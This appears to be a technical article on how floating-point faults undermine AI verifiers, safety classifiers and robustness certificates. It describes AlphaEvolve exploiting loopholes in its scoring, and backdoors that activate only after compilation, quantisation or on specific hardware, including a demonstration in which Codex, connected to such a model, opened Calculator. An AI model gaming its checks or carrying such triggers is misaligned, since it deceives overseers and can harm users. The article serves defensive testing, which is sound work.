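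Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but that would normally give infinity, not zero. Fixed-width integers typically roll over. In an unsigned 16-bit integer, for example, 65,535 + 1 gives 0. Lehman and colleagues don't specify the number type, so the force calculation may have used an integer somewhere, or a later step may have turned an infinity into zero.

The number type affects which defence would have worked. A test for non-finite values catches an infinite force but misses a zero that came from an integer. A check against basic physics catches both. Stopping a 20-tonne aircraft from 60 metres per second within 100 metres takes an average force of about 360,000 newtons, so a simulator that reports such a stop with less force has made an error.

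Two other stories in the collection involve time steps instead of overflow. In one, Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures, using a simple method to calculate their motion one short step at a time. The method worked well at normal speeds, but errors built up during fast movements. Creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from these errors and swam impossibly fast.

In a later project by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator used longer time steps for soft robots with fewer cells. The search settled on robots with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the simulator pushed them out again, and the robots vibrated their way across the floor. Because the search controlled body size, it also indirectly controlled how accurately the simulator evaluated each robot. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, set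 a larger minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

### AlphaEvolve's verifiers

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and rewrite programs, and a scoring program called a verifier selects which ones to keep. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tested it on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36.

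Most of the evolved programs were themselves search programs with a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds. One call to a language model could therefore lead to millions of scored candidates, which is enough to find very rare faults.

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem. One cause was a verifier that checked a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (x − 0.3)(x − 0.4) passes because it is zero at 0.3 and 0.4 and positive at the other test points, but at 0.35 it is −0.0025. This error does not come from rounding, so exact arithmetic at the same eleven points would not fix it.

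The first problem the team attempted had a similar weakness. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the verifier estimated integrals numerically. Sooner or later the search always produced a highly irregular function whose estimate was badly wrong, which gave it an impossibly high score. The researchers say they would now allow only bounded step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals, so that a simple sum gives the area. This excludes smooth functions, but a step function can have many steps. In a related problem, AlphaEvolve improved the best known bound with a step function that had 50,000 steps.

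The mathematician Terence Tao, a co-author of the study, describes a different weakness in *math discovery at scale* (2025). One task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The verifier treated two distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, which made their distances indistinguishable to the verifier.

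The final verifier divided the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so shrinking that side to a thousandth of its length made the penalty for the same error a million times larger. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which each corner was the same distance from three others, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but it found none in which each corner was the same distance from four others.

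These cases need different repairs, and a wider number format fixes only some of them.

| Fault | Example | Do more digits help? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding or overflow | Feldt's enormous force becomes zero | Usually | A wider format or exact arithmetic |
| Coarse sampling | A function is negative between test points | No | Finer sampling, or a bound that covers the gaps |
| Forgiving tolerance | Polygon corners almost coincide | Only if the tolerance shrinks too | Exact equality, or a tolerance that depends on the object's size |

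### Tolerance checks on generated GPU kernels

Tolerances also affect which AI-written code is used. A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as softmax or matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. Language models now write kernels, and a test program called a validator checks whether each kernel's outputs match those of a trusted version within a tolerance. The result is often used as a reward or to choose which kernel to keep, so the search can spread any fault that the validator misses to more kernels. A faulty softmax kernel could also corrupt the scores of a safety classifier that uses it.

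A common test accepts a kernel if each output x is close enough to the trusted output y:

|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol × |y|

Here atol and rtol are the absolute and relative tolerances. The benchmark KernelBench, for example, makes this comparison on five random inputs of the same shape.

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested 24 kernels, 9 of which contained planted mistakes of a kind language models make. All 9 passed a check that used fixed input shapes. Sarkar then fuzzed each kernel with 30 generated inputs in float32 and 30 in float16, deliberately including awkward sizes such as 1, 3 and 1,025. A separate program computed the right answer in float64 and rounded it to the format under test. This method flagged all 9 faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. With one more faulty kernel and one more correct one, the verdicts were the same on five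 types of graphics processor.

One of the planted faults shows why the sizes matter. A softmax kernel usually works on blocks whose length is a power of two and puts a filler value in any unused places. The filler should be minus infinity, because its exponential is 0. The faulty kernel used 0, whose exponential is 1. If a row has three logits of 0 and one filler, each probability comes out as 0.25 instead of 0.33. A row of 256 leaves no unused places, so the fault has no effect. The kernel failed 6 of 10 tests at boundary sizes and none of 10 at regular sizes.

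The perfect result is weaker evidence than it looks. The planted faults are slips in formulas, such as a missing factor or a wrong constant, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the method finds overflow or rounding errors. Sarkar also points out that it doesn't measure how often a real model makes these mistakes. The sample is small, and even if the nine faulty kernels were chosen at random, catching all nine would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. It is also unclear how many of the nine are real GPU code, since the paper's text counts four and its list shows eight.

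The fixed-shape check may also have been unusually lenient. One fault drops a factor of 0.5 from GELU, a function common in language models, which doubles every output. For an input of 1, the right answer is about 0.84 and the faulty kernel returns 1.68. Only a very loose tolerance or inputs close to zero would let this pass. Sarkar recommends tighter tolerances for faults of this type, and with them a fixed-shape check might have caught several of the nine.

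*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets the tolerance by measurement. For each input, the audit runs the trusted version in float32 and float64 and finds the relative difference that 99% of the outputs stay within. A kernel may differ from the trusted float32 output by up to four times that amount, plus an absolute allowance calculated in the same way. For example, a measured difference of 0.00002 gives a relative allowance of 0.00008. The relative allowance has a fixed ceiling of 0.001, so a measured difference of 0.0003, which would give 0.0012, leads the audit to record the case as unresolved. A kernel fails if it returns NaN or infinity where the trusted output is finite.

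The team used this audit to check six existing validators on 716 kernels. Depending on the validator, 52% to 67% of the kernels it had accepted failed the audit, excluding those the audit could not decide. A kernel could also fail for using a forbidden library or misreporting its running time, and the collection included examples built for the test, so these percentages are not rates of numerical error.

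Because the audit was strict, it approved a kernel for only 62 of 232 tasks (27%) in a separate comparison, while the existing validators did so for 40% to 91%. But at most two (3%) of the audit's 62 choices were unsafe, compared with 15% to 41% of the validators' choices.

### Defences and their costs

Fixing exploits one at a time may never end. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm that searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their energy model, the next search broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. A few general defences, starting with those that take the least effort, should catch most faults before anyone has to diagnose them individually.

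The scoring program should reject non-finite scores and scores outside the possible range before it ranks candidates. The check takes a few comparisons per candidate. It sometimes discards a good candidate whose score overflowed in a short number format, and it misses errors that produce ordinary-looking numbers, such as the zero in Feldt's example.

The program can also reject inputs that floating-point arithmetic handles badly. In one AlphaEvolve problem about points in a plane, the verifier gave a score of minus infinity if two points were too close together or three were nearly in line. In another, about cylinders that all touch one another, the verifier required every contact to lie inside a cube 100 units wide, because the search could use nearly parallel cylinders to exploit numerical inaccuracies. Such rules take little computation but may exclude valid solutions. If the search averages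 scores, it should mark a rejected candidate with a separate status instead of minus infinity.

Recomputing the winners' scores in higher precision adds little computing time if there are few winners. Suppose a round has 100,000 candidates and the more precise calculation takes 50 times as long. Rescoring the best 100 then adds 5% to the computing time. The program should rescore in every round, before the winners produce offspring, because by the end of the search the whole population may have inherited the same fault. If most of the 100 fail, the program has to continue down the list, which takes longer. Rescoring only the top candidates also misses any good candidate that the first calculation ranked too low.

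The second calculation should use more sample points as well as more digits. For a problem about the size of polynomials on a circle, Georgiev and colleagues tested a limited number of points during the search and checked the finished solutions on a denser set. Higher precision at the original points would not have tested the gaps between them.

Exact arithmetic avoids rounding by storing numbers as ratios of whole numbers. For one problem, the AlphaEvolve team compared a fast floating-point verifier, which they call "leaky", with a slower but more reliable one that used fractions. The time and memory needed depend on the calculation, because the whole numbers can grow very long. Each squaring roughly doubles the number of digits, so twenty successive squarings can turn a three-digit number into one with about three million digits. Fractions also can't represent the square root of 2 or most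 exponentials exactly.

Restricting a problem can sometimes make exact arithmetic possible. To count how often points lie on lines, the team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made every test exact but excluded arrangements that cannot exist on such a grid.

A search can also use approximate arithmetic throughout if a proof then shows that an exact version of the best result exists. AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres that can all touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Its solution had tiny overlaps, but their total was below about 10^−20, small enough to prove mathematically that the solution could be turned into an exact arrangement. This method needs a theorem suited to the problem, and there is unlikely to be one for a harm score.

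Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and rounds outwards so that the true value always stays between them. It can also bound a function between test points. For example, when x ranges from 0.3 to 0.4, the first factor of the earlier function, (x − 0.3)(x − 0.4), lies between 0 and 0.1 and the second between −0.1 and 0, so the product lies between −0.01 and 0. The verifier can no longer certify that the function is never negative. If it narrows the range to 0.34 to 0.35, the bounds become −0.003 and −0.002, which proves that the function is negative there.

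Interval arithmetic requires extra computation, and its bounds may be too wide to support a conclusion. If x lies between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. Splitting the range into smaller pieces narrows the bounds, but each piece needs its own calculation.

Once a score has an error bound, the search should rank candidates by the worst score within that bound. A candidate that scores 0.95 with a possible error of 0.10 then counts as 0.85, and ranks below one that scores 0.90 with a possible error of 0.01, which counts as 0.89. Tao reports that AlphaEvolve could even choose its own sampling settings, provided the score allowed conservatively for the resulting error. The soft robots had similar control over their time step, but their simulator did not penalise them for the inaccuracy.

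The AlphaEvolve team used worst-case scoring for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. Their verifier counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move, not just at the moments AlphaEvolve had listed. For a three-dimensional version, the guaranteed volume was 1.81, less than 2% below the team's best estimate of 1.84 and still above the estimated volumes of two earlier designs, 1.74 and 1.77. The verifier needed careful programming because standard geometry libraries were too slow and accumulated errors that were hard to control.

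The last defence is to have someone inspect scores that look too good, as Feldt did. A program can flag a score that beats a known limit or improves far faster than expected. Each alert takes an expert's time to check, and a fault that adds only a little to a score will not trigger one.

The program should not reject these candidates automatically, because some surprising results are correct. In a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly when a certain inequality holds, but AlphaEvolve's results indicated that it holds slightly more often. The verifier was working correctly, and the researchers had overlooked the consequences of one of the problem's conditions. They proposed two new inequalities as a result, and another mathematician later proved both.

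## Testing a model on the arithmetic that will run it

A team may test a safety classifier on one machine and run it on another. If the two machines round differently, some scores will differ too, so passing a test on the first machine is weaker evidence of how the classifier will perform on the second than it seems.

Changing the order of addition is enough to cause this. Suppose a program computes d, the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit, by adding 2048, 1, 1 and −2048 in float16. The exact answer is 2, but float16 numbers just above 2048 are 2 apart, and 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048.

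| Order of addition | Steps | d | Decision at a threshold of 0.8 (d = 1.386) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 2048 + 1 gives 2048; adding 1 gives 2048; subtracting 2048 gives 0 | 0 | allow |
| Small numbers first | 1 + 1 gives 2; adding 2048 gives 2050; subtracting 2048 gives 2 | 2 | block |

Most systems keep their running sums in float32, where the rounding step is about 8,000 times smaller than in float16. Adding the numbers in a different order then usually changes a logit only slightly, and the decision changes only if the score was already close to the threshold.

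Several ordinary changes affect the order of the operations or the rounding of their results:

| Change | Effect on the arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Processors split long sums into different numbers of parts, and some replace subnormal numbers with zero |
| Compiler | It merges operations and works out constants in advance |
| Library or driver | It may use a different algorithm for the same layer |
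| Batch size | The library may choose one routine for a single item and another for ten |
| Number format | Every step rounds to a finer or coarser set of values |

A deep-learning compiler turns a model into faster code for a particular chip. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe a small model that computes 0.1x + 0.3, subtracts 0.1 and divides by the square root of 1. The compiler may replace these steps with 0.1x + 0.2, which is mathematically equivalent. But for x = 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, the original steps give 0.30000000000000004 and the merged version gives 0.3.

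### What a robustness certificate proves

Mathematical proofs about a model are the claims most exposed to this problem. An ordinary robustness test tries some altered inputs and checks whether any of them changes the classifier's decision. A verifier tries to prove that every input within a distance ε of an input x receives the same label as x, and such a proof is called a robustness certificate. Most of the research concerns small image classifiers, where the distance measures how much the pixels change.

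A complete verifier can in principle settle every case, but it is slow. A conservative verifier is faster and leaves some robust inputs uncertified. One conservative method needs only two quantities. The margin is the winning label's logit minus the runner-up's, and the Lipschitz constant L limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance. The method certifies an input if

margin > L × ε

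If the margin is 0.5, L is 4 and ε is 0.1, the margin can fall by at most 0.4. It stays at 0.1 or above, so the label can't change.

This reasoning holds for real numbers, but suppose rounding can shift the computed margin by up to 0.06. The true margin at x may then be only 0.44, and at some nearby input it may be 0.04. If rounding lowers the margin at that input by 0.06, the computed margin is −0.02, and the running network gives the input a different label. The certificate is then wrong for the running network, even though it is correct for the same network in exact arithmetic.

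Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this happens with real verifiers. For 32 images from each of two datasets, they used a darkened version that MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had declared robust. They looked for counterexamples in five PyTorch implementations of the same network layers, two on CPUs and three on NVIDIA GPUs, and found them for 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation.

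The number of images with counterexamples depended heavily on the implementation, even though the weights and proofs were the same. One GPU routine had counterexamples for 8 of its 64 images. Another, which uses a faster algorithm with larger rounding errors, had them for 32.

Jia and Rinard had to look for images close to the limit of what the verifier would accept, whereas Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, started from unaltered test images. For 9,671 of these, they found a nearby image that a conventionally trained handwritten-digit network labelled differently. In 1,531 of these cases (15.8%), a verifier wrongly certified a distance that included the counterexample. With β-CROWN, a widely used conservative verifier, and a much smaller network, the share was 2.6%.

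These percentages depend on the method of measuring distance, because software also computes distances in floating point and can round them down. Jin and colleagues tested this on 45 simple linear classifiers. Using ordinary computed distances, they found violations in 44, with a success rate of up to 23%. When they replaced each distance with a guaranteed upper limit, they found violations in only 11, and the highest rate was 0.16%. They did not repeat the stricter test on neural networks, so the 15.8% probably includes many counterexamples that were really just outside the radius. A guarantee should have no exceptions, but most of these exceptions would not matter to someone who only wants to know roughly how robust a classifier is.

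### Conservative rounding

Jin and colleagues point out that subtracting a fixed amount from the computed radius does not make it safe to certify, because the error depends on the data and on the number of operations. They could easily construct a linear classifier for which even subtracting 0.1 was not enough.

Conservative rounding uses the interval arithmetic described earlier for scoring code to calculate the allowance rather than guess it. The verifier then certifies only the lower limit of the radius.

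For a linear classifier with two inputs, the certified radius is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, the distance from the input to the line where the label changes. With weights of 3 and 4, inputs of 0.5 and 1, and b = 0, this is 5.5 / 5, exactly 1.1. The nearest float32 number is about 1.10000002, so rounding to nearest slightly overstates the radius. Rounding down gives about 1.0999999, which is within the true radius. When Jin and colleagues used conservative rounding on randomly generated linear classifiers, their attack's success rate fell from about 50% to zero.

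Rounding the verifier's own calculation conservatively is only half the job, because the network rounds as well. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found that verifiers with careful rounding still certified networks that behaved quite differently in use. The team had deliberately altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on how the computer carried out a sum. One altered network had the following accuracy on the same test images:

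| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

An engineer who tested this network in batches of ten on a graphics processor would have found no problem with either library, but the network would have misclassified almost every digit when images arrived one at a time.

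Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on their altered networks. Every configuration missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks. In one of these two, the behaviour depended on the number format, and all ten configurations missed it because they reasoned about a single format. The other network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments the team tried, so running it in all eight would not have exposed the behaviour either.

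Doing the verifier's arithmetic with unlimited precision does not help, because it only proves what the network would do without rounding. A verifier could cover every possible order of addition, but finding the order that gives the worst result is probably too slow in general. Szász and colleagues conclude that a practical verifier has to assume a particular environment. If the order of operations is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules, interval arithmetic gives a valid guarantee.

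Jia and Rinard proposed that every verifier come with a statement of which implementations its results cover. An auditor can ask for the same statement in any certificate. A certificate that specifies a model file but no number format, library or hardware covers only the mathematical model.

### What a floating-point certificate costs

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied the margin method described above. He started with a formally verified certifier that used exact fractions, so its own calculation had no rounding error. On three conventionally trained float32 image classifiers, he searched the neighbourhood of every certified test image at the usual radius and found no counterexample. False certificates existed only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, far below any change that matters in practice.

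He then altered the weights of each network to increase its rounding errors. The altered digit classifier got 98.33% of test images right, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network labelled differently. For the other two altered networks he found 204 and 370 such cases, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images. The real totals may be higher because the search was not exhaustive.

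If a team trained its own float32 classifier of this kind, rounding is therefore unlikely to make the certificate false. But if the model file came from an untrusted source, the certificate could be false for ordinary images, and measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

Murray's own certifier adds a rounding allowance to the margin test. It calculates how far the floating-point outputs can be from the exact ones anywhere within the radius, and checks that nothing can overflow. It rejected every false certificate he had found. On the altered networks, it certified nothing at the usual radii.

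The table shows how many test inputs it certified for six conventionally trained networks. The last column uses extra measurements from running each network in float64 before deployment.

| Network's task | Ignoring the network's rounding | Allowing for rounding | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
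| Characters, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| Particle physics | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Small colour photographs | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

Allowing for rounding removed few certificates except on the colour photographs, whose many inputs lead to larger worst-case errors. In float64, it removed none. The certifier takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop.

The method certified nothing in float16 because its bound on rounding error was too large to be useful. The worst-case relative error of a sum grows roughly with the number of terms times the format's rounding unit, which is 1/2,048 for float16. The photographs have 3,072 input values, so the worst-case error is about 1.5 times the combined size of the terms. In float32 it is about 0.0002 times. The bound would also be useless for a language model with 4,096 values per position if the model added in float16. Many processors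 multiply float16 numbers but add the products in float32, which is much more accurate. Murray leaves this case to future work.

His theory also assumes standard rounding and a plain type of network. He avoided running his models through TensorFlow because its float32 calculations replace subnormal numbers with zero. He extended the theory to cover that behaviour but not merged operations or hardware-specific routines.

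General-purpose tools for proving properties of programs can model floating-point arithmetic directly, but they often fail on neural networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran eight such tools on 912 verification tasks, with three ways of handling mathematical functions. In the simplest setup, ESBMC reached a verdict on 162 tasks, all correctly, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC got 371 right but wrongly reported a violation in 121. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring ten false properties true.

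Certificates that cover the arithmetic used in deployment are not yet practical for safety classifiers built on language models. Developers have to rely on tests, which can't cover every input but can run on the same hardware as the deployed classifier.

### Compilers that change a model's behaviour

Many teams check a downloaded model before compiling it. Chen and colleagues asked whether compilation could switch on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. They used unmodified public compilers, so the attacker in their study controlled only the model file.

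Researchers tested backdoors in six image classifiers with three compilers (PyTorch's own, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime) on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor. Before compilation, the trigger had no more effect than chance, and four backdoor detectors scored the models similarly to clean ones. After compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label in 96.6% to 100% of cases. On ordinary images, the compiled models' predictions matched the originals' at least 99.9% of the time.

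The effect also appeared in four text classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, where the success rate rose from chance to 99%. Two compilers beyond the first three gave a success rate of 100% on an image classifier.

Chen and colleagues prepared a model with a trigger meant to work only under PyTorch's compiler on the graphics processor. The trigger worked 99.8% of the time there and about 10.8% of the time, which is chance level, in each of the other five configurations. Tests run only in those five would have missed it.

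The team also studied models that nobody had tampered with. They compiled 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and searched for image patterns that reliably made the compiled version disagree with the original. They found such patterns for 31 of the 100 models.

The paper calls these "natural triggers", which makes them sound more alarming than they are. The search began by adjusting an image until the model's two highest logits were almost equal, so that any rounding difference could change the label. The patterns were also large. This is good evidence that compilation can change the decisions of reputable models, but not that it gives an outsider an easy way to control them. For a safety classifier, the equivalent of such an image is a request whose score is almost exactly at the threshold.

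Chen and colleagues considered two defences. The first was to train the downloaded model a little further before using it:

| Model | Trigger success before | After further training | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 10 classes | 100% | 24.4% | 10.0% |
| VGG16, 10 classes | 100% | 18.4% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18, 100 classes | 99.99% | 4.8% | 1.1% |

This weakened the planted backdoor considerably but did not remove it, and natural triggers remained. Further training also needs labelled data and computing time, and changes the model the team has just checked.

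The second defence was to prove that the compiler preserves the model's behaviour. Existing methods cover a limited set of transformations and look for logical errors. Rounding differences occur even when a compiler works as intended, so these methods don't rule them out. A useful proof would have to put a bound on the size of the differences, and no tool for this was available.

Quantisation can be a trigger too. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work, including *Exploiting LLM Quantization* by Egashira and colleagues (2024), on models that look harmless at full precision but misbehave once the user quantises them. Quantisation leaves more room for this than compilation does because it changes the weights. With 16 evenly spaced levels from −1 to 1, for example, rounding can move a weight by up to 0.067. After compiling normally trained models, Chen and colleagues measured output differences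 of only about a millionth or less.

Quantisation usually reduces an honestly trained safety classifier's accuracy only slightly, but that is no guarantee for a file of unknown origin. If a team downloads a model in bfloat16 and serves it in 4 bits, it has to run the safety tests on the 4-bit version rather than rely on someone else's results for the bfloat16 file.

### Identical weights on an Apple and an NVIDIA machine

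In November 2026 the security company CertiK showed that a model can be prepared to behave differently on different hardware, without compilation or quantisation. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a test in which the team connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to such a model and typed the same harmless greeting twice. Codex opened the Calculator program when the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor.

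The weight files on the two machines had identical SHA-256 digests, which are commonly used to confirm that a download is genuine. The model's code did not look up the device's name. In both runs, Codex had permission to run commands on the local computer, so the model only had to request one. According to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), the technique can also make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

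Before working with a whole model, CertiK used a small, harmless test to isolate a difference between the machines. The team generated 4,096 bfloat16 values of plus or minus 2^−130 and doubled them on both machines. The correct products, plus or minus 2^−129, are subnormal numbers that bfloat16 can represent exactly. As a reference, an ordinary processor did the multiplication in float32 and rounded the results to bfloat16.

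| Machine | PyTorch backend | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mac with an M5 Max chip | MPS | Zero for all 4,096 products |
| NVIDIA A100 | CUDA | All 4,096 products correct, including the sign |

The test doesn't show at which step the Mac lost the numbers. They may have become zero before, during or after the multiplication.

A number near 10^−39 has no noticeable influence on an honestly trained model. CertiK's result depended on weights prepared to respond to the difference, so it is a warning about untrusted model files, not a reason to distrust Macs. CertiK made the file itself and demonstrated it on two machines, which shows that such files can exist but not how common they are.

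*FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) reports a similar result on a wider range of hardware. A version of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, behaved normally except on one chosen platform, where it wrote code with exploitable security flaws. The platforms included NVIDIA graphics processors, Google's TPUs and server processors from Amazon and Alibaba. The flaws appeared without any special wording in the prompt, and the model's general usefulness stayed about the same.

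A backdoor that depends only on the platform is easier to find than one with a secret trigger, which can go undetected through any number of ordinary test prompts. The platform-dependent backdoor should appear in a normal test of code quality on that platform. Eisenbarth describes the weakness as a gap between the time of checking and the time of use, and the simplest way to narrow that gap is to repeat the check where the model will run.

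### An acceptance test

Before a classifier or monitor goes into service, the team can run the same inputs through every configuration it plans to use and compare the results. Two types of processor, two number formats and three batch sizes already make 12 configurations. The test needs the following steps:

1. Record the digest of the weights, the hardware, the compiler and its settings, the driver, the batch size and the number format for each configuration.
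2. Choose a reference configuration, preferably one in float32, and store its logits for every test input.
3. Run the same inputs in every other configuration, and run each configuration twice to see how much it varies by itself.
4. Report the largest change in d as well as the average, and the number of scores that are not finite.
5. Count the decisions that change, separately for "block" to "allow" and "allow" to "block".

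The choice of test inputs matters more than their number. Chen and colleagues compared models' decisions on 100 randomly chosen images before and after compilation. No decision changed for any of the three models, three compilers and two processors they tested, yet the same compilers could activate a backdoor. Even for differences that no one planted, finding no changes in 100 inputs is compatible with a true rate of changed decisions of up to about 3%.

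Most of the test inputs should have d close to the threshold. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and 50,000 of them have d spread evenly within 0.1 of the threshold. If a new driver lowers every d by 0.01, about 2,500 requests a day will change from "block" to "allow". A random sample of 1,000 requests has a 78% chance of containing none of them, while a sample of 1,000 requests from within 0.1 of the threshold would contain about 50.

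A team can collect these inputs from its own logs if it stores d instead of a rounded probability. The set also needs clearly harmful and clearly harmless examples. Normal rounding can't cause a change in one of those, so even a single change calls for an investigation.

No single limit on changed decisions suits every case. Changes to requests near the threshold do little harm on average if equal numbers go in each direction, because the classifier was already unsure about those requests. If most of the changes go from "block" to "allow", the scores have shifted, and the team should either reset the threshold for that configuration or reject the configuration. The same applies to a monitor if most of the changes are alarms it no longer raises.

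When the model controls an agent, the test has to compare actions as well as text. In CertiK's demonstration, the important difference was a request to run a program. The test should therefore run in an isolated environment with the same tools the agent will have when deployed, and record every tool call.

CertiK's multiplication test is a useful addition because it takes less than a second and needs no model. A team can run it on each machine and keep the result with the other records. If the answer changes after an update, the arithmetic has changed and the team should run the full test. An unchanged answer proves little, since the test covers only one operation on one kind of number.

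The full test should run again after any change to the compiler, driver, library, number format, hardware or permitted batch sizes. With 20,000 inputs and 12 configurations, it needs 240,000 classifications, which is only 2.4% of one day's work for the service in the example. Learning about the changes is harder, because a cloud provider may replace hardware or update a driver without notice. The service can log the versions at every start and block any combination that has not passed the test.

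This procedure should catch platform-dependent behaviour that ordinary inputs reveal and most accidental differences, which have also caused faults in live services. It will miss a backdoor whose trigger is not among the test inputs. For a model from an unknown source, the team also needs to know who made the file and should limit what the model can do, because an agent without permission to run commands could not have opened the Calculator.

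### Deterministic computation

Deterministic computation uses a fixed order of operations, so the same input always produces the same output on a given configuration. A safety classifier's score then no longer depends on which other requests share its batch. An auditor can reproduce a disputed decision exactly, and the acceptance test no longer has to cover every batch size.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Thinking Machines Lab, shows how much ordinary systems vary. The company sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large language model with random sampling switched off and received 80 different answers. When it used routines that gave the same result at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

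Generating 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with standard vLLM and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better routine for one part of the model cut the deterministic time to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard version. Later in 2025, the developers of SGLang, another program for serving language models, reported an average slowdown of about 34% for its deterministic mode.

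Partial measures can require much less computation. Matching the rounding positions, as Ke and colleagues did in tests in 2026, added about 1% to 11% to the training computation. That was enough to keep training stable, but a certificate that relies on an exact order of operations would need the complete version.

A slowdown of 34% to 60% is a lot for a service whose main expense is generating text. It's much easier to accept for the safety classifier alone. If the classifier accounts for 5% of the computing cost, slowing it by 60% adds 3% to the total.

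It takes even less compute to score every request in the ordinary way and rescore only those near the threshold on a fixed, deterministic configuration. In the earlier example, 0.5% of requests had a d within 0.1 of the threshold. Rescoring them at 1.6 times the usual compute per request adds 0.8% to the classifier's total. The range has to be wider than the largest difference that the acceptance test found between configurations, or some changed decisions will fall outside it.

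Different machines can give different results for the same input even when each one is deterministic. The Mac in CertiK's test returned zero all 4,096 times. A team that serves the same classifier on both kinds of machine still has to test both, or send all the close cases to one of them.

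## Finding numerical failures by static analysis and fuzzing

An acceptance test uses inputs the team already has, so it can miss a calculation that fails only when an intermediate value falls in a narrow range. Testers have four main ways to look for such failures. Static analysis calculates bounds on the values each operation can take, without running the program. Fuzzing runs the program on many generated inputs. A tester can also run two implementations on the same input and compare the results, or run one implementation repeatedly with slightly different rounding and measure how much the result changes.

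| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Operations whose inputs could leave their safe range, however rarely | Operations it has no rule for, and often whether any real input causes the failure | Little computing, but someone has to sort out the false alarms |
| Fuzzing | Specific inputs that fail | Failures the search never reaches, and wrong finite results unless the tester has a way to recognise them | Seconds to days of computing |
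| Comparing implementations | Wrong results that look normal | Errors that both implementations share | A second implementation and a well-chosen tolerance |
| Perturbing the rounding | Results that depend heavily on rounding | Errors that are the same in every run, such as a wrong constant | Ten or more slow runs per input |

### Static analysis and the early tools

Suppose a static analyser has established that a guard model's logits lie between −20 and 20. Since e^20 is about 485 million, it correctly warns that plain softmax can overflow in float16. If the program subtracts the largest logit first, no difference can exceed 0, so the exponentials can't overflow. But an analyser that uses simple interval arithmetic treats the logit and the maximum as unrelated, so it puts their difference between −40 and 40 and still warns of overflow.

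Ma, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *NUMFUZZ*, name such false alarms as one weakness of existing methods. Another is that solving exact constraints on floating-point numbers takes a lot of computing. Fuzzing avoids both problems, but ordinary fuzzers ignore how floating-point numbers are stored. A fuzzer that adds small amounts to 1 takes a very long time to reach an overflow, while flipping the top exponent bit of 1 in float32 gives infinity at once.

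Four tools led up to the current work:

- TensorFuzz (2018) brought coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks, keeping an input for further changes if it produced internal activity unlike any seen before.
- DEBAR (2020) applied static analysis to network architectures and tracked linear relations between values to reduce false alarms.
- GRIST (2021) used gradients to move an input towards a failure instead of changing it at random.
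- RANUM (2023) combined the two previous approaches and also suggested repairs, in the form of limits for clipping values before a risky operation.

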